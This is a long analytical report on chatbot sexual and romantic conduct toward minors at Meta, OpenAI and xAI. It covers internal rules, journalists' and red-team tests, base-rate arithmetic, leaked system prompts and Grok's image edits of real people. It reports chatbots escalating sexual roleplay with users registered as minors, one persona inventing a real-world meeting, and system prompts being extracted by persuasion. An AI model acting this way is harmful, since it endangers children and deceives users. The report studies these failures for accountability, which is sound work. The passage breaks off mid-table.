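
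The direction that Stone described, to block explicit conversation for "at least younger teens", also leaves open what a 16-year-old may do, and it allows romance that is not explicit. In the March exchange, the employees mentioned that colleagues were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be allowed to use. If this is accurate, Meta was developing romance as a product for minors, which is close to *specified* behaviour. The Content Risk Standards would also be less likely to have permitted romance by mistake, because a team that planned to offer it to teenagers would need rules that allowed it. The messages do not show whether Meta released these chatbots in that form.

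The rejected parental controls are weaker evidence of what Meta wanted the chatbots to do. Meta was competing hard for users of every kind, and a company might reject an off switch because it wants teenagers to use the product for homework. The refusal does show that Meta turned down a safeguard its own staff had requested. In its reply to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* (2026), Meta said parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram. The staff, however, had asked for a way to turn the chatbots off. Meta announced further controls in October 2025, and in January 2026 it paused teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready.

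New Mexico chose which messages to quote, so they cannot show how common such objections were or what else Zuckerberg said. The state won its case in August 2026, and Education Week (2026) reports that the judge's order included restrictions on chatbots.

### Adults, minors and what Meta knew

Meta clearly intended to let adults have romantic conversations with its chatbots, and explicit ones within a roleplay, so this behaviour counts as permitted in the grid. The exemption and the February meeting summary, which became public separately, are both evidence of that intent. After the Journal's report, Meta changed the rules for teenagers but kept romantic roleplay for adults.

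Such a permission applies whether or not the adult wanted romance. Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef who had had a stroke and was showing signs of dementia, was fatally injured in a fall while travelling to meet a Meta chatbot. It had told him that it was real and given him an address in New York. Horwitz told Hendrix that only the chatbot had directly pushed for physical romantic contact. He also said that flirting was "fully baked in" to Meta's companions. The flirting would be specified behaviour if Meta's staff had written it into the personas, but proving that would require the personas' instructions.

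Meta's written rules allowed its chatbots to talk romantically with minors. No document made public so far shows that Meta meant to permit explicit talk with younger teenagers, and the employee's message from February 2024 suggests that Zuckerberg opposed it. According to the same message, he also opposed romance between adults and under-18 characters. Yet The Wall Street Journal found in April 2025 that adults could still engage in romantic roleplay with characters who described themselves as high-school students. Either Zuckerberg had changed his mind, or Meta had failed to carry out his reported wishes for more than a year, or somebody had overruled him, which seems unlikely.

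The Journal quoted an internal note in which an employee warned that Meta AI would produce inappropriate content within a few prompts, even if a tester said they were 13. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that Meta's own tests later became evidence in New Mexico, where an expert witness cited violations of the company's content policies up to 67% of the time. The employee's note partly supports Stone, because it describes the chatbot as breaking Meta's rules rather than following them. But it also means that staff knew the rules were not working, so the company could not claim to have been unaware of the problem.

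Parents had much less information. Meta's guide for them described its AI tools as "available to everyone" and did not mention companionship or romantic roleplay. Whoever wrote the guide may not have known about the exemption, but an outsider who relied on Meta's published documents would have concluded that it did not permit any romantic roleplay.

Outside warnings also affect how to interpret Meta's later conduct. In a letter of 29 April, senators told Zuckerberg that the chatbots' conduct was no "innocent oversight" (U.S. Senate, 2025). On 27 May, the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) and his counterparts in 27 other states asked whether Meta had removed guardrails to allow sexual or romantic roleplay, and whether under-18s could still use it. Both letters relied on the Journal's report, so they add no independent evidence of what the chatbots did. But they show that their recipients,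 Meta's chief executive and chief legal officer, had been asked to look into the matter.

The passage about romantic talk with children stayed in the rulebook for about ten weeks after the second letter. Even if the passage began as an oversight, Meta by then had a strong reason to check its rules. The attorneys general wanted answers by 10 June, two months before Meta called the examples erroneous. Any reply Meta sent would show whether it believed at the time that its chatbots were allowed to have romantic conversations with children.

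## Meta AI: test conversations and the charge that testers caused the behaviour

The letters that senators and attorneys general sent to Meta in spring 2025 relied on test conversations held by Wall Street Journal reporters, who had learned that Meta's staff were worried about the company's chatbots. The reporters began testing in January 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1040*, and published their findings on 26 April. They held hundreds of conversations with Meta AI and with user-made personas, posing as people of various ages and registering some of their accounts to 13-year-olds. Meta replied that the testers had manipulated its products and that real teenagers hardly ever received sexual responses.

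### Who led the conversations

Meta AI often resisted, refusing some requests outright and trying to steer users who presented themselves as children towards something innocent, such as building a snowman, but a simple request was regularly enough to return it to the sexual topic. Once a scene was romantic, the chatbot moved quickly from a walk on the beach to kissing and declarations of desire, and then described sex acts if the user responded warmly. In the licensed voice of the wrestler John Cena, it asked a user who gave her age as 14 to confirm that she wanted to continue, then took part in a graphic scene.

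Some of the user-made personas needed less encouragement.

| Chatbot | What the tester contributed | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Took part in a romantic scene and agreed to continue | Introduced kissing and desire, then described sex acts |
| A persona that Meta recommended as "popular" | Opened the chat | Began with a joke about being "friends with benefits" |
| Personas with overtly sexual names | Chose the persona | Tried to steer the conversation towards sexting |
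| A persona presented as a high-school student | Said he was 43 and asked it to direct the story | Proposed meeting at a real café near him, and later invented a romantic encounter |

Under the grid, the "popular" persona initiated, although its creator may have written the joke, just as creators on Character.AI write greetings. The personas with sexual names are weaker evidence of unprompted behaviour, because anyone who picks one has in effect asked for sexual content. Meta AI is a mixed case, since it escalated the conversation itself but waited for the user to agree before becoming explicit.

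The high-school persona is the most informative. The tester's request to direct the story did not mention romance, and he had just given the chatbot a strong reason to avoid it. According to the Journal, some personas used details from a test account to steer towards romantic encounters, and this one claimed to come from the reporter's city. The previous autumn, Zuckerberg had asked managers why the chatbots could not draw on users' profiles. If the app was supplying those details to the model, the offer to meet nearby depended partly on a feature Meta had built, but the romance could still have come from the persona or the model.

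The Journal did not report how many conversations turned sexual. It used words such as "often", "regularly" and "routinely", so readers cannot calculate a rate from its results.

### Capability, tendency and frequency

A Meta spokesman called the use that the Journal described "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". He also referred to people who "spend hours manipulating our products". To judge this objection, it helps to separate three claims that someone might make about a chatbot:

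- It *can* produce sexual replies to a supposed minor, under at least some conditions (capability).
- It *tends to* produce them under stated conditions, for example after a neutral opening (tendency).
- It produces them *this often* in ordinary use (frequency, or the base rate).

Frequency depends both on the chatbot's tendencies and on what its users do. If s stands for a type of situation, then

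frequency = Σ P(s) × P(sexual reply | s)

where P(s) is the share of replies that the chatbot gives in that situation, and P(sexual reply | s) is the chance that such a reply is sexual. The figures in this example are invented.

| Situation | Share of all replies | Chance that a reply is sexual | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework, searches and small talk | 99% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
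| Romantic roleplay | 0.9% | 1% | 0.009% |
| The user presses for sexual content | 0.1% | 10% | 0.010% |
| All replies | 100% | | 0.020% |

If 10% of a chatbot's replies are sexual when a tester always presses for sexual content, but only 0.02% are in ordinary use, the test would overstate the usual frequency by a factor of 500. It also wouldn't show how the chatbot responds to a question about homework. But it would prove that the chatbot can produce sexual replies. Leading prompts therefore invalidate claims about how often a chatbot produces sexual replies or how it tends to behave when nobody leads it, but not claims about what it can do.

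Showing that the chatbot could produce explicit conversations was enough to refute some of Meta's assurances. According to people familiar with the deals, the company had told actors that it would prevent sexually explicit use of the voices it licensed from them. A single explicit conversation in Cena's voice shows that Meta had failed to prevent this, however hard the tester worked to get it. It would not show that teenagers who asked the Cena voice about wrestling were at much risk.

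Meta's description of the prompts also doesn't fit all the tests. In some, the user began by stating their age and school grade. This should have made a sexual reply less likely, but Meta AI worked the user's age into the roleplay. When one tester asked what would happen if a police officer walked in on a scene with a 17-year-old, the chatbot described its character's arrest and the end of his career. The Journal took this as a sign that the chatbots were aware of doing wrong. A more cautious reading is that the model could identify the scene as illegal but generated it anyway. Either way, Meta can't easily blame the behaviour on a failure to register the user's age.

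The claim about "hours" of manipulation is also doubtful, because an employee wrote in the internal note mentioned in the previous section that a few prompts were enough. Many of the tests may still have been long and leading. Full transcripts, including the refusals, would show how many were.

Meta has itself used accounts that pose as children. eWeek's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* describes a months-long project that sent such prompts to rival companies' chatbots. An internal document from the outsourcing firm Covalen called it "comprehensive AI safety benchmarking". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, disputed that using dummy child accounts on this scale was standard industry practice. A company can consistently use such tests to compare chatbots and object when a newspaper treats them as typical use, but it then has a harder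 time maintaining that the results are merely hypothetical.

These tests cannot show what a company intended. The AI Incident Database labels the intent behind the Meta incident "Unintentional", but it marks the label as machine-classified, and nothing in the conversations supports it. The exemption Meta wrote into its rules suggests that sexualised roleplay with adults was intended.

### What 0.02% could mean

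Meta also said that, over 30 days, sexual content made up 0.02% of the responses that users under 18 received from Meta AI and AI Studio, its service for making personas. Gülen (2025), in *Meta AI caught in unsafe conversations with underage users*, and EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find* both report the figure.

Outside testers cannot produce a figure like the 0.02% rate, or one response in 5,000, because only Meta can see what all its users receive. The figure also contradicts the spokesman's remark that the use was hypothetical. The responses it counts went to accounts that Meta itself classed as belonging to minors.

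How many teenagers this affects depends on how the sexual responses are distributed. Suppose, hypothetically, that a teenager receives 500 responses in the month. The expected number of sexual ones is 500 × 0.0002 = 0.1. If each response carries the same independent risk, the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0002)^500 ≈ 9.5%

But sexual responses probably come in runs, because a model continues the story so far. If they come in runs of 20, the expected number of runs per teenager is 0.1/20 = 0.005, and the chance of encountering at least one run is 1 − e^−0.005, or about 0.5%. Sexual responses may also go mainly to particular teenagers, such as those who use romantic personas. The table applies each pattern to one million teenagers, an invented number that is small compared with the nearly one billion people who used Meta AI each month, according to the South Carolina Attorney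 General's letter.

| How the sexual responses fall | Teenagers who receive any | Average number for each of them |
|---|---|---|
| Independently across all teenagers | about 95,000 | about 1 |
| In runs of 20 | about 5,000 | about 20 |
| Only to a particular 1% of teenagers | about 10,000 | about 10 |

Each row adds up to 100,000 sexual responses out of 500 million, or 0.02%. Under the first pattern, almost one teenager in ten would see a stray sexual remark. Under the second, one in 200 would have something like the extended scenes that the Journal described, and the rest would see no sexual responses. Meta's percentage is compatible with both patterns, so it does not show that such scenes were rare enough to ignore. But it is evidence against any suggestion that most teenagers who used the chatbots were having sexual conversations with them.

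The total number of responses also affects the rate. Meta AI is in the search bar of Meta's apps, so many of the responses were presumably answers to quick questions. If companionship chats made up 5% of responses (another invented figure) and contained all the sexual ones, the rate within those chats would be 0.4%, or one in 250.

The figure could also change with the definition of "sexual content". Meta's statement, as Gülen reports it, did not define the term or explain how the company had measured it. To count messages at this scale, Meta almost certainly used a classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories. If the classifier followed Meta's Content Risk Standards, which then allowed "romantic or sensual" talk with children, it could have left out a declaration of love to a 13-year-old. If there were nine such messages for every explicit one, including them would raise the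 total from 0.02% to 0.2%.

Classifier mistakes could also make the published figure too high, because when almost every message is innocent, even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged one innocent response in 10,000 would give a figure of 0.01%, half of Meta's, even if there were no sexual content at all.

Misstated ages probably have the opposite effect. Teenagers who register as adults get the roleplay that Meta allows adults, and they are missing from the under-18 figures if Meta counts by registered age. There may be many of them. In November 2026 Meta announced that it would extend worldwide a system that estimates users' ages from their behaviour, whatever birthday they gave. Playtech's *Meta introduce verificarea automată a vârstei pe Instagram, Facebook și Threads* (2026) reports that Meta expected this to give millions of teenagers extra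 protection.

Meta could settle much of this dispute from its own records by publishing how many under-18 users received any sexual or romantic response, how many each received, and how often the chatbot, rather than the user, introduced the sexual or romantic content. It could then repeat the count using its age estimates instead of registered birthdays.

### Meta's own red-team results

Meta's internal tests gave a very different figure, with policy violations up to 67% of the time. Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, cited it as an expert witness in the New Mexico trial, according to NYU Tandon. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026), published on 16 February during the trial, appears to concern the same tests.

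The word "unreleased" matters because tests of a product that had not reached the public would not show how often Meta's released chatbots failed, and could not directly confirm the newspaper's findings. NYU Tandon refers only to Meta's "AI chatbots", which suggests the ones that teenagers were already using. Companies red-team products before release to find such faults, so a bad result at that stage can be a sign that the process is working, and it matters less than what the company does next.

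The figure is also narrower than it first seems, because "up to" implies that 67% was the highest of several rates, and content policies cover much besides sex. A reader would need the prompts, the number of attempts in each category, the age given for the test user, and the rule for what counted as a failure to interpret it.

Red-teamers choose prompts because they expect trouble, so even a perfectly documented failure rate would not be a base rate for failures in ordinary use. If they drop the prompts that a chatbot handles well and keep refining the others, the failure rate rises although the chatbot has not changed. In the formula above, they measure P(sexual reply | s) for a few difficult situations but not P(s), the share of ordinary use that those situations make up.

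A high failure rate and a very low base rate can therefore both be correct. Suppose a chatbot gives a sexual reply to 67% of hostile prompts and to no others, and that three in every 10,000 prompts from real teenagers are hostile. Sexual replies would then make up 0.67 × 0.0003, or about 0.02%, of its replies to teenagers. This example shows only that neither of Meta's two percentages refutes the other. It doesn't reconcile them, because they come from different tests and probably different products.

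The 67% failure rate still matters to parents, because a safeguard is needed when a teenager's conversation turns towards sex. If the hostile prompts resembled what teenagers type, a safeguard that failed two times in three would offer them little protection. If the prompts were elaborate tricks that only a specialist would devise, the figure would be much less worrying. Running the same prompts on successive versions would also show whether Meta was making progress, although the results would not be base rates.

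The jury found that Meta had misled users about safety and enabled child sexual exploitation on its platforms, according to *C4D and the Courts* by Cybersecurity for Democracy, which McCoy co-directs. The six-week trial covered much more than chatbots, so we cannot tell from the verdict what the jurors thought of the 67% figure.

### What Meta changed, and how quickly

Meta began changing its products before the Journal published. It gave teenagers' accounts a version of Meta AI that went no further than kissing, and it sharply limited explicit audio conversations in the celebrity voices. Some personas that had presented themselves as minors started to call themselves "ageless", though they sometimes contradicted this later in the chat.

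These fixes worked unevenly. In the last days before publication, Meta AI still often played out romantic scenes with users who said they were underage, probably because the new protection depended on the age registered for the account. An app can check a registered birthday before the conversation starts, but when a user types their age, the model has to detect it and act on it instead of continuing the scene. The "ageless" personas had a similar problem, because changing a character's description does not remove everything else that makes the model play it as a teenager.

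Testing started in January and the teenagers' version existed by late April, so Meta took less than four months to restrict the behaviour, and possibly much less, since it could not respond to the findings before seeing them. That speed is evidence that Meta could control the behaviour and could probably have restricted it earlier. It shows that keeping the behaviour was not technically necessary, but not that Meta had wanted it. Combined with the employee's note, it makes the delay look like a matter of priorities.

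A slow fix may mean only that the problem is difficult, but removing a single persona is not difficult. In February 2025 the Journal gave Meta transcripts in which a user-made persona with an overtly sexual name steered conversations towards fantasies in which it played a child. Two months later the persona was still on Meta's platforms. Meta may have had no part in its design, but after February the company could not say that it was unaware of it. Either Meta had decided to leave the persona up, which would make the behaviour "permitted" in the grid, or it had failed to act on a specific warning, which would be a failure of moderation.

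Meta made more changes after its rulebook was published that August. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025) reports that Meta said it would train its chatbots not to engage teenagers in romantic or sexualised conversation. Meta also restricted minors' access to personas such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl", leaving them with characters for education and creativity. If users had made these two personas, the bar on user-made characters that Zuckerberg reportedly approved in 2024 was not fully working.

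In October 2025 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced that from early 2026 parents would be able to block individual AI characters or turn off all one-to-one chats with them (Mosseri and Wang, 2025, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*). They said teenagers could already reach only a limited group of characters, on subjects such as sport and hobbies, with no romance.

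On 23 January 2026, before parents had received the controls, Meta announced in a note added to the same post that it was "temporarily pausing" teenagers' access to all existing AI characters worldwide, starting in the coming weeks, while it built a new version. The pause also covered people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software suspected of being teenagers. Oreskovic (2026), in *Meta halts teen access to AI characters*, points out that Meta added the note quietly, days before the New Mexico trial.

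Meta said it paused teenagers' access to the characters because it was building something better. That may be true, but it does not explain the pause by itself, since companies usually keep an old product running until its replacement is ready, and Meta did so for adults. The approaching trial and the difficulty of making the characters reliably safe each gave Meta a reason to treat teenagers differently, and the timing is consistent with either. The pause does show that Meta could cut teenagers off from the characters without first fixing what the model said.

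Teenagers kept access to the general assistant, with default settings that Meta says are inspired by film ratings for ages 13 and over. Meta gave no date for the characters' return, and its later additions have concerned what parents can see of their teenagers' use of the assistant. In April 2026 it let parents see the topics of their teenagers' queries to the AI features inside its social apps, and on 5 October it began extending this to the separate Meta AI app. Hutchinson (2026) explains in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* that parents who turn on supervision can see the previous seven days' topics but not the conversations. They can also choose a stricter "Limited Content" setting.

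Showing parents only the topics protects a teenager's privacy, which is a good reason for the design. But a parent who sees a worrying topic cannot tell whether the teenager or the chatbot raised it. Meta describes the list as what a teenager "has been asking" about, which implies that the teenager raised the topics.

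## ChatGPT and Grok: sexual content as a published option

OpenAI publishes its chatbot rules, whereas Meta's became public only because Reuters obtained them. Since May 2024, OpenAI has posted successive versions of the Model Spec, which sets out how the models behind ChatGPT should behave, and has repeatedly revised the rules on sexual content. In July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceXAI), began openly offering a flirtatious companion called Ani in its Grok app.

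When a company publicly states its intention, a former employee doesn't need to reveal it. The dispute is then about whether the product stayed within the stated limits and what the company knew when it didn't.

### Erotica in successive versions of the Model Spec

OpenAI banned erotica before it published any Model Spec. Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety there, told Wired that in 2021 his team found a lot of GPT-3 traffic turning into sexual fantasies. According to GMX, he also said the AI might steer users towards erotic roleplay they had not intended. OpenAI responded by prohibiting erotic content across its platforms. His account fits the complaints of AI Dungeon players, whose game ran on GPT-3 at the time.

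OpenAI's first Model Spec kept a broad ban on "not safe for work" content. Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* quotes the rule as covering anything inappropriate in a professional setting, including erotica. But OpenAI also said it was exploring whether to allow such content in age-appropriate contexts.

OpenAI illustrates many of its rules with a sample request and graded answers. One sample, a request for a steamy story about two people on a train, appears in several versions of the rules, so it shows how the limit on sexual content moved. GZERO Media reproduced the 2024 grading, and the later ones come from the versions OpenAI published in February and October 2025.

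| Version | Rule | Answers marked as acceptable | Answer marked as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | No "not safe for work" content | A refusal | A story that opens with sexual tension |
| February 2025 | No erotica, except in scientific, historical, news, creative or other suitable contexts | A refusal, or a story that stays non-explicit | An explicit story |
| October 2025 | Nearly the same, with "artistic" in place of "creative" | A non-explicit story, with a note that the assistant can't write explicit content | An explicit story |

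In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec began one of its acceptable answers with the same sentence that had begun the unacceptable answer in 2024. By October, OpenAI no longer listed a plain refusal as acceptable. These edits were small but deliberate, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that staff from across the company approve the final text. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presented the February changes as part of a commitment to "intellectual freedom".

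In both 2025 versions, sexual content involving minors is the only category OpenAI calls "prohibited", which means the assistant must never produce it, whether the minors are real or fictional.

The October version also changed who could override each rule. OpenAI put the rule on minors at the "root" level, where nothing can override it. It put the erotica rule at the "system" level, where users and outside developers can't override it but OpenAI can, through hidden instructions called system messages. OpenAI listed the user's age as one reason to vary rules at this level, so it could allow erotica for adults without changing the published rule. It promised to be open about significant changes made this way but acknowledged that users might not know a system message existed.

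In December 2025 OpenAI updated its Model Spec with principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists romantic or sexualised roleplay among the areas where the model should take extra care. GuardML's *OpenAI's Under-18 Principles*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the model must avoid immersive romantic roleplay and first-person intimacy with minors.

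### The April 2025 "bug"

On 28 April 2025, two days after The Wall Street Journal published its tests of Meta AI, TechCrunch published tests of ChatGPT. Preston and Lawler (2025), in *Openai Archive*, report that the testers used accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17, opened with a sexual request and were refused only once. TechCrunch's *OpenAI is fixing a ‘bug’ that allowed minors to generate erotic conversations* (2025) reports that ChatGPT wrote graphic erotica for these accounts and sometimes encouraged the user to ask for something more explicit.

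In the grid's terms, the user made the first sexual turn and the chatbot escalated. The results show only how ChatGPT responded when a user registered as a minor asked for sexual content. Like the Journal's tests of Meta AI, they don't measure how often such exchanges occur.

OpenAI confirmed the behaviour and blamed a bug. In a statement reproduced by htxt.co.za, a spokesperson said that the Model Spec "clearly restricts sensitive content like erotica to narrow contexts" and that the company was deploying a fix.

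If "bug" means that the replies broke OpenAI's own rules, the claim is true, and anyone can check it. The version of the rules that OpenAI published on 11 April was in force during the tests, and its erotica rule matched the one from February. OpenAI had marked explicit stories as violations more than two months before TechCrunch's report, so it could not have invented the rule in response. Meta's spokesman also said that romantic chats with children broke company policy, but the policies he meant were unpublished, and the rulebook Reuters obtained allowed such chats.

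The spokesperson's summary made the rule sound stricter than it was. It gave science, history and news as examples of permitted contexts but left out "creative", the broadest one on the list. Fortune (2025) described the February update as a relaxation that permitted written erotica in appropriate contexts. The train example makes it hard to defend the replies on the grounds that sexual roleplay is creative writing, because OpenAI marked an explicit version of a plainly fictional story as a violation.

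The erotica rule also applied to users of all ages, so the same replies would have broken it on an adult's account. Sending identical requests from adult accounts would help locate the fault. If adults received the same replies, ChatGPT was failing to apply the rule regardless of the user's registered age. It would be much stranger if ChatGPT refused adults but granted teenagers' requests.

"Bug" can also mean that a particular fault caused the replies, like the reversed sign in OpenAI's GPT-2 experiment. The spokesperson did not identify a fault, so outsiders can't check whether there was one. According to OpenAI's 2026 account, its models can depart from the Spec because training lags behind a new rule, accidentally teaches the wrong behaviour or doesn't cover an unusual situation, or because a model applies what it learned in ways nobody intended. OpenAI also tries to write the Spec up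 to three months ahead of what its models do. In February 2025 it had just decided to accept mildly sexual stories. If it then trained ChatGPT to refuse less often, the explicit replies may have been an accidental but fairly foreseeable result of a deliberate change that went too far.

A published rule is useful evidence of intention even though a company can break it knowingly. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, listed the ability to identify whether a response is intended among the reasons to publish one. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% suspicion that a company wanted some behaviour. Suppose too that companies that want it publish a rule against it 20% of the time, and companies that don't want it do so 90% of the time. (All three numbers are invented.) After seeing such a rule, the reader's suspicion should fall to

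(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 9%

The remaining 9% covers the possibility that a company publishes one policy and tolerates another. Internal test results would help rule this out by showing whether staff had already seen the replies and did nothing about them, which the Spec can't establish. The Spec also covers only the model, as OpenAI points out, and whether to put a separate filter on teenagers' accounts is a product decision.

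There may also be no relevant rule to check. The April rule covered erotica, and a chatbot can flirt without writing any. Brandom (2025) reported in *OpenAI will apply new restrictions to ChatGPT users under 18* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first promised in September 2025 to train ChatGPT to stop flirting with under-18s. If ChatGPT had flirted with a 15-year-old in July 2025, OpenAI could not have cited its erotica rule to show that this was a bug.

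Since March 2026 OpenAI has also published tests called Model Spec Evals, which estimate how closely its models follow each part of the Model Spec. The tests make it harder for OpenAI to hide violations it tolerates. But they use few examples for a very large document, and OpenAI chose them.

### Adult mode

On 14 October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" from December. When this attracted more attention than he expected, he posted again to say that erotica was just one example of giving adults more freedom, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Scrambles to Clear Up His ChatGPT Porn Post*. He also said that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

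OpenAI had already written in the February Spec that it was exploring a "grown-up mode", and it told Fortune that the October announcement built on the Spec. Thirteen days after Altman's first post, it published the version of the Spec that let it vary the erotica rule by age. These steps are strong evidence that OpenAI intended to offer erotica to adults. Every public version of the plan excluded minors, so the steps are not evidence that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to write erotica for the teenage accounts in April.

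OpenAI missed the December date and then a target in the first quarter of 2026. When it postponed the launch again, it said it needed to work on things that mattered to more users, including the model's intelligence and personality. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* quotes the company as saying it still believed in "treating adults like adults". OpenAI put the feature on hold indefinitely in March 2026.

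OpenAI described this as a matter of focus, the same reason it had given for scrapping its video app Sora less than a week earlier. The feature had also met opposition. Slashdot's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Erotic Mode*, quoting TechCrunch, describes a heated meeting in January at which one of OpenAI's advisers warned that it might be building a "sexy suicide coach". Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, reports that investors were worried and that Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president of product policy, had spoken out against the feature. OpenAI later fired her. It says it did so because of an allegation of sex discrimination, which she denies, and not because of her opposition. The end of Sora makes the company's explanation believable, but the worries of investors and advisers may also have made the feature easier to drop.

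As of September 2026, OpenAI had neither launched the adult mode it had announced nor set a launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotica, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

If OpenAI launches adult mode, a transcript will become weaker evidence of a malfunction. At present, an explicit story written on request breaks the rule regardless of who receives it. Under adult mode, the story would be allowed for a verified adult but not for a teenager, and only the account's records would show which of them had received it.

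Much would then depend on how OpenAI establishes age. In January 2026 it began introducing software that estimates users' ages and treats them as under 18 when the result is uncertain. As an invented example, suppose that 100,000 of a million users are teenagers, and that the software recognises 90% of them but wrongly classes 5% of adults as teenagers. It would miss 10,000 teenagers and restrict 45,000 adults. A stricter setting would catch more teenagers but annoy more adults. Tom's Guide reported that some adults had already complained of being treated as teenagers. Requiring proof of age before unlocking erotica, as Altman's phrase "verified adults" implies, would stop most of the missed teenagers from getting access automatically.

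OpenAI has since released ChatGPT for Teens, and in August 2026 it revised the Spec's principles on how the assistant should relate to teenagers. In October 2026 Common Sense Media, the nonprofit whose assessment Kentucky cited against Character.AI, reported that the promised safeguards were not working as described (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, adds that the chatbot failed in five key areas. These findings concern teenage safety in general, not erotica specifically, but they show that a product can fail to follow a detailed public rule.

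### Ani and her system prompt

xAI built romance into its character Ani, an animated, anime-style young woman who talks to the user aloud. The app kept an affection score that changed with what the user said, and a high enough score reportedly unlocked more revealing clothes. As with Replika's erotic selfies, staff had to build these features, so Ani's romantic behaviour counts as *specified* in the grid.

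Ani's dialogue is harder to classify, because the model composes each reply. In July 2025 users circulated what they said was her system prompt. It reportedly contained instructions for the model to play a jealous girlfriend who was in love with the user, to be sexually explicit and to take the lead. In August, after a tip from a researcher, 404 Media reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for several of its personas, including Ani.

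The August report makes it hard to doubt that xAI wrote a romantic persona for Ani, because the wording was found on the company's own website. The instruction to take the lead sexually is less certain, because it comes from the July text, which only circulated online. If it is genuine, it is important because xAI would have told Ani to initiate sexual content as well as allowing it.

Even if the prompt is genuine, it accounts for only part of a conversation. Suppose a man tells Ani that he had lunch with a colleague, and Ani sulks. xAI specified this kind of reaction, because the prompt called for extreme jealousy. If Ani then urges him to resign so that he never sees the colleague again, the model has gone beyond its instructions. This is still a fairly natural extension of the role, and a company that tells a chatbot to be extremely jealous should expect some unpleasant behaviour.

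### How far to trust prompts, app code and release notes

People often obtain a system prompt by persuading the chatbot to recite it. This is weak evidence by itself, since a language model can invent a plausible prompt. Repeating the request in fresh conversations helps, because real wording is more likely to recur than invented wording. This check is less useful once a supposed prompt has spread online, because a model that has seen the text in its training data, or can search for it, may repeat it consistently even if it was never the real prompt.

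The table compares this with other kinds of product evidence.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt recited by the chatbot | Wording worth checking elsewhere | The model may have invented or altered it |
| A prompt in the app's or website's code | The company wrote or at least distributed the wording | It may be old or unused, or only part of what the model receives |
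| Code for a feature, such as an affection score | Somebody built the feature | The company may never have switched it on |
| Release notes | When the company announced a change, and how it described it | The company chooses what to mention |
| Published rules | What the company said it intended on a given date | Training and private instructions may differ |

Code is strongest as evidence when it matches what users see. An affection score found only in an app's files could be an abandoned experiment. If users also see the score rise and the character's clothes change, the code and the behaviour confirm each other.

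Release notes are useful for dates but often vague about content. In the 18 August entry of its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI describes the Spec update as adding "additional clarity" about relational interactions with teenagers. A parent could not tell from this phrase whether the rules had become stricter. OpenAI keeps dated copies of the Spec online, and comparing the old and new versions line by line would show what changed.

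A leaked prompt that does not mention flirting does not show that the flirting was unintended, because the developer may have produced it through fine-tuning. Leaked prompts are therefore much better evidence that a behaviour was specified than that it was emergent.

### Grok's edits of real people's photographs

The other controversy over Grok began with its users. Grok has its own account on X, Musk's social network, and someone who found a woman's photograph there could ask it to put her in a bikini. Grok would then post the altered picture publicly. Cases surfaced in May 2025, and by late December such requests had become a trend, aimed mostly at women and girls.

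Replika and Ani send sexual messages to the user, whereas these edits usually harm someone who took no part in the conversation. Users asked for nearly all of the edits, but that does not answer the complaint of the person harmed.

The scale was large, though the counts measure different things. Reuters counted 102 requests for Grok to edit images to put women in bikinis during ten minutes on 2 January 2026, or about 610 an hour. A separate analysis covering 24 hours on 5 and 6 January estimated that Grok was producing 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudified" images an hour, 84 times as many as the five leading deepfake sites combined. The second rate is about eleven times the first, but the two are compatible because Reuters counted requests for one kind of edit, while the later analysis counted a broader range of finished images after several more days of publicity.

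Researchers who examined 20,000 Grok images from the last week of December estimated from appearance that 2% showed people aged 18 or younger. That figure covers all images of people who looked that young, not only sexualised ones. The researchers counted 30 images (0.15%) of "young or very young" women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. The nonprofit AI Forensics reported worse material from Grok's separate website and app, where almost 10% of 800 recovered items were photorealistic sexual images of people who looked very young. Those roughly 80 items are too many to dismiss as an isolated failure, but 10% is not the rate for everything the website and app produced, because the sample included only items that could be recovered.

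X held the people making the requests responsible. A spokesperson said that the company removed illegal content, and that anyone who prompted Grok to make it would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This comparison leaves out xAI's role, since Grok made the pictures and, on X, published them.

On 14 January Musk said he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images generated by Grok. The AI Forensics findings, which Wired had reported a week earlier, apparently contradict him, though pictures of girls in bikinis would not. xAI answered journalists' requests for comment with the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies".

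The company restricted the tool in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Grok's account on X stopped posting generated images for people without a paid subscription | Everyone could still use X's "Edit image" button and Grok's own website and app |
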